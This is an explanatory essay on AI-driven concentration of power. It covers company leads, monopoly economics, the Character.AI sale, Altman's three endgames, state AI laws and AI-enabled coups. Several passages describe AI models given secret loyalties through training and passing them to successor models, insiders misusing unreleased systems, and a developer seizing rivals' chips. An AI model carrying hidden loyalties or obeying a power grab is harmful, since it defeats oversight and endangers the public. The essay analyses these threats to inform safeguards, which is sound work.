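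Leaders might do still better if progress kept accelerating. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers two companies on the same growth curve, one further along than the other. If company A is three months ahead of company B and research output doubles every year, A will always produce 1.19 times as much as B. But if each doubling takes half as long as the one before, starting with 12 months, then 6, then 3, a company t months along the curve produces 24/(24 − t) times its original output, so A's proportional lead over B grows.

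| Months from now | A's output relative to B's, if output doubles every year | A's output relative to B's, if each doubling takes half as long |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.19 | 1.14 |
| 12 | 1.19 | 1.33 |
| 18 | 1.19 | 2 |
| 20 | 1.19 | 4 |

In this example, B always reaches A's level three months later, but it falls further behind because A advances more in each three-month period than in the one before. The formula would give A infinite output in month 21, so at some point a shortage of chips, electricity or time for experiments must slow A's growth. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

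A company that was briefly far ahead could try to make its lead permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that it might file patents on an unprecedented scale, or use its influence to shape regulation in its favour. Its rivals could still respond by hiring its staff, copying its published methods or asking a court to break it up. These responses take months or years, which is fast enough on the steady curve but too slow near the end of the accelerating one.

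### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

Naam, who worked at Microsoft for thirteen years, doubts that one company will dominate the market. People found it hard to leave Windows because so many developers wrote programs for it. He argues that language models don't lock users in this way, and that people can remain able to switch between them with almost no difficulty. He thinks competition among several closed companies is much less risky than a single laboratory, and that open weights reduce the risk of monopoly further.

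Businesses seem to avoid relying on a single AI supplier. A chart in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) shows the share of enterprises running three or more families of AI models rising from 68 to 81 per cent. A company that already uses three suppliers can move work away from one that raises its prices.

But easy switching does not rule out a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several can. Suppose it costs $10 billion a year to develop a leading model and $50 a year to serve each customer. One company with a billion customers would have annual costs of $60 per customer. If five companies split those customers equally and each developed its own model, their costs would be $100 per customer. The single company could undercut smaller rivals even if customers could leave it in a minute.

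That example is too pessimistic in some ways. Customers may pay extra for models that are good at different things, and a company that downloads open weights doesn't pay for their development. Investors have also funded several expensive developers at once. A few large suppliers therefore seem more likely than a single one, as long as investors keep funding them.

The technology writer Doctorow (2026), in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, doubts that competition among AI companies will last. He thinks the biggest ones may never make a profit and, because they can't lock in customers, would gain from a moratorium that kept competitors out. Wheeler (2026), a former chair of the US communications regulator, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those that hit the American railroads could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.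 Both arguments expose a weakness in Naam's case, because if customers can always leave for a cheaper supplier, suppliers earn little, and those with less money may fail or sell themselves to a richer one.

Individuals may also find it harder than businesses to switch AI systems. A bank's programmers can redirect a task to another model with a few lines of code. Someone whose agent has managed her diary, health and family arrangements for ten years would have to teach a new one a great deal, unless she could transfer the old agent's records.

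### What users kept when Character.AI was for sale

Character.AI hosts AI characters that many people talk to as companions. The company was once worth more than $1 billion but announced bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. According to Futurism, it had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. TechSpot reported that 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats.

In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. It said the service would keep running and user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The company could sell users' conversations along with the platform, even though users had written half of every conversation and many had invented the characters.

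A user who distrusts the buyer can leave, but can't take the companion along. A character consists of a description, a history of conversations and the company's model, so copying the description into another service would produce a character that answered differently. American bankruptcy law gives users some protection by restricting sales of personal data that would break the seller's own privacy policy. This protects their privacy better than their control, because the new owner can still change how the characters behave.

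The buyer of a company that hosted personal agents could learn about users' debts and illnesses and change what their agents recommended. Legislators could reduce the danger by giving people a right to move an agent's memory and settings to another supplier in a usable form. Since 2003, a similar rule has required American mobile phone companies to let customers keep their numbers when they switch. Changing suppliers would still change the agent's underlying model, so only someone who held a copy of the weights could keep the same agent through a sale.

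### Altman's three endgames

The three endgames Altman described to OpenAI's staff in October differ in how many holders of power would remain. The fullest account is a Chinese-language article by 龙, *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, which draws on The Information's report. According to 龙, Altman said OpenAI would have to decide within a year which one to promote.

He leans towards an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed such a body that could inspect systems, require audits and track computing power and energy use. Many developers could keep operating under this plan, but every country with frontier models would have to join.

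Altman calls another endgame the "Demis plan", after DeepMind's co-founder and former head, Demis Hassabis. About ten years ago, Hassabis suggested a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. The leading developers would merge, or release their work through one body that supplied new models to the participating countries. That would end the race between developers but also create the central holder of power that supporters of dispersal fear. Member states could at least watch each other, as they do on CERN's council, where each has a vote.

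The last is the "Eliezer plan", named after Yudkowsky, in which a company that achieved self-improving AI would use its new wealth to take computing power away from every other developer and "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) quotes Altman as saying, "Obviously I think that one's terrible." By 龙's account, he mentioned it only for completeness, and some employees took it as a criticism of Anthropic. The name is somewhat unfair to Yudkowsky, who wrote about destroying chips to illustrate how drastic an act would be needed to stop others from building dangerous AI.

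Inspection is the only one of the three that keeps power dispersed, but AI is harder to inspect than uranium. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but a better training method might fit in a short document. Nuclear inspectors also need the host country's cooperation. North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. Altman admits that both inspection and a merger would take large-scale coordination. Without that coordination, the leading developer may be able to choose the endgame alone.

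### When a ruler no longer needs willing soldiers

In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers acted slowly or avoided using force. Lawmakers got into the building and voted to end martial law within three hours of the declaration. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it partly credited the vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

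Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways security forces restrain a government. The government can't badly mistreat them or the people they come from, since they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. AI police and soldiers would weaken both restraints if they obeyed whoever controlled them.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. A plot that needs fewer people is less likely to be exposed. Suppose a coup needs the help of 200 people, and each independently has a 3 per cent chance of refusing in a way that exposes the plot. The chance that nobody exposes it is only 0.2 per cent. If AI does the work of all but five of them, that chance rises to 86 per cent.

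People don't decide independently, because fear and courage spread. They also refuse less reliably than the calculation implies. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. Still, most of those plotters had to persuade or deceive a large part of an army, and many would-be plotters presumably never tried.

Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors, one of which is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a leader. A president might order military AI that obeys the president, or a chief executive might replace staff with AIs that obey the chief executive. Nobody would need to hide anything, because each purchase could look like ordinary cost-cutting.

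AI could also have secret loyalties. Someone with access to a model's training might make it serve them while it appeared to serve everyone, and it might behave perfectly until they needed it. If developers then used that model to help train later ones, it could pass the loyalty on to a whole army of successors, without the repeated recruiting a corrupt general has to do as followers retire.

The remaining factor is exclusive access to very capable AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of an unreleased system and gradually use it for their own purposes. They could have it plan a campaign, find weaknesses in other organisations' computers, or write propaganda, all without asking colleagues for help. The paper adds that anyone who stole the system could do the same. Faster AI research would increase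 this danger, because each month of secrecy would put insiders further ahead.

### Whether the remedies would work

Davidson and colleagues want developers to publish rules that forbid their AIs from helping with a coup, and to make the AIs follow them even when the company's own leaders ask for help. Developers would also check models for secret loyalties, protect them against tampering, and monitor how insiders use the most capable ones. Governments would require these measures and set rules for their own use of AI, so that military systems serve the law rather than one official.

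An AI that refuses illegal orders could restore some of the protection that soldiers provide, but only if an army uses different AIs. Ten thousand drones that run the same model will all refuse or all obey, so they offer no more protection than a single soldier would. Suppose a model has an 80 per cent chance of refusing to take part in a coup. If the whole army uses that model, there is a 20 per cent chance that it will obey the plotters. If the plotters need three parts of the army, and each uses an independently built model with the same chance of refusing, the chance that all three obey is 0.8 per cent. Models trained on similar data would be less independent, but a government would still gain a lot by buying from several suppliers.

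Obedience to the law has limits too. In March 1933, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The vote looked lawful, but the Nazis had arrested Communist deputies and stationed stormtroopers in the chamber. An AI that checked only whether the formal procedure had been followed might have accepted the result. Letting the AI judge the circumstances as well might have led it to refuse, but it could then also wrongly refuse a legitimate government's orders. That risk is much smaller if the AI can only decline to act and leaves courts and people to decide what happens next. An AI that could arrest the president would itself be the guardian that some supporters of handover imagine.

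The people these remedies are supposed to restrain would control most of them. A chief executive who can change the training rules can remove the rule against coups, and a log of insiders' requests is useless if only those insiders can read it. Someone independent would have to run the checks, with powers that the company's leaders could not take away.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has an unusual check on its leaders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are not allowed to hold the company's stock directly, elects a majority of Anthropic's board, as Fortune described in October 2026. Since a board can dismiss a chief executive, the trust gives people without a direct stake in the share price some power over Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei.

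Anthropic's seven co-founders have most of the remaining control. Through their holding company, they own a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything except the election of that majority. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but this won't reduce their vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although the company's rules allow it to be amended. Public shareholders who dislike how the founders use an unreleased model can do little except sell their shares.

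Formal power over a board may also fail in a crisis. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. The board had acted within its powers, but it couldn't run the company without the staff. Employees could use the same leverage against a chief executive who tried to misuse AI, but they would lose it if AI did their work, as soldiers would if AI replaced them.

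### The accord and the companies' own standards

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start before they have a common standard to apply. The News International reports that a White House task force is also working on procedures for reporting hacks and rogue models.

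Voluntary commitments can still change what companies do, especially when the government is an important customer. But a company that breaks one faces no legal penalty, and the next president could drop the accord. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves told British lawmakers in October that voluntary pledges were not enough, according to *Anthropic's call for binding AI rules marks a threshold* (Linford, 2026). Reuters had reported that both also wanted control over what their evaluators publish.

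METR's work at Anthropic shows how much that control matters. METR published criticism and could say openly that Anthropic had removed evidence, so readers could allow for the omission. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review appeared, Anthropic said in a securities filing that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Still, Anthropic had invited METR in and could decline to do so again.

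According to 龙, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would support independent evaluators inside each company and set rules for reporting incidents, but its founders disagree about whether it should test models itself. If the same companies fund the authority and choose its leaders, it could be useful for sharing safety practices but would struggle to discipline a member that provided a third of its support.

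### What state law requires

Unlike the accord, laws in three American states bind the companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. According to the trade publication The Paypers, New York's RAISE Act will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue from 1 January 2027. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 will go further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so.

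Whistleblower protection may be the most useful of these rules against a plot inside a company, because an employee might be outsiders' only source of information. OpenAI recently dismissed three employees who worked on safety, saying they had improperly shared information with outside organisations, and 龙 reports that some of their colleagues privately doubt the company's commitment to safety. The dismissals may have been justified, but they show how hard it is for staff to know in advance which warnings the law would protect.

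The penalties are small. A first violation in New York can cost a company up to $1 million, which Meta takes in from advertising in about two minutes. A public finding that a company had broken the law might hurt it more, by alarming its customers and investors. The companies also write the safety frameworks they have to publish. California requires them to follow their frameworks and publicly explain any major changes, but they can still lower their own standards.

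| Check | Does it bind? | Who can change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Yes, within the company | The company, through its amendment procedure |
| Safety frameworks | Yes, once a company has published one under state law | The company that wrote it |
| White House accord | No | The companies and the president |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Yes, though New York's and Illinois's start in 2027 | State legislatures, and Congress, which can override all three |

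The developers can lobby legislators, but they can't repeal a state law themselves. But none of the three laws was designed to prevent a coup. California defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident. If a few insiders used AI to take over a government without much bloodshed, the takeover might not meet that definition.

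Anthropic has proposed a stronger federal law. According to 龙, its draft bill would let the Commerce Department stop a company from training or using a model that could kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Companies would also need two independent safety assessments a year. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, object that such rules would burden newer developers and lead to regulatory capture, in which established companies use the regulator against their competitors. The bill would also give great power to the president, who appoints the commerce secretary and could press for action against a hostile company while sparing a friendly one.

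All these measures apply to companies, but a head of government is much better placed to stage a coup. Yoon already commanded an army and needed nobody's permission to send it to parliament. In the United States, Congress could use its control over military spending to require that the armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, that outside inspectors test it for secret loyalties, and that it refuse orders to act against Congress or the courts. Congress could set those conditions much more easily before the armed forces depended on AI, while soldiers could still refuse an order to ignore the conditions.
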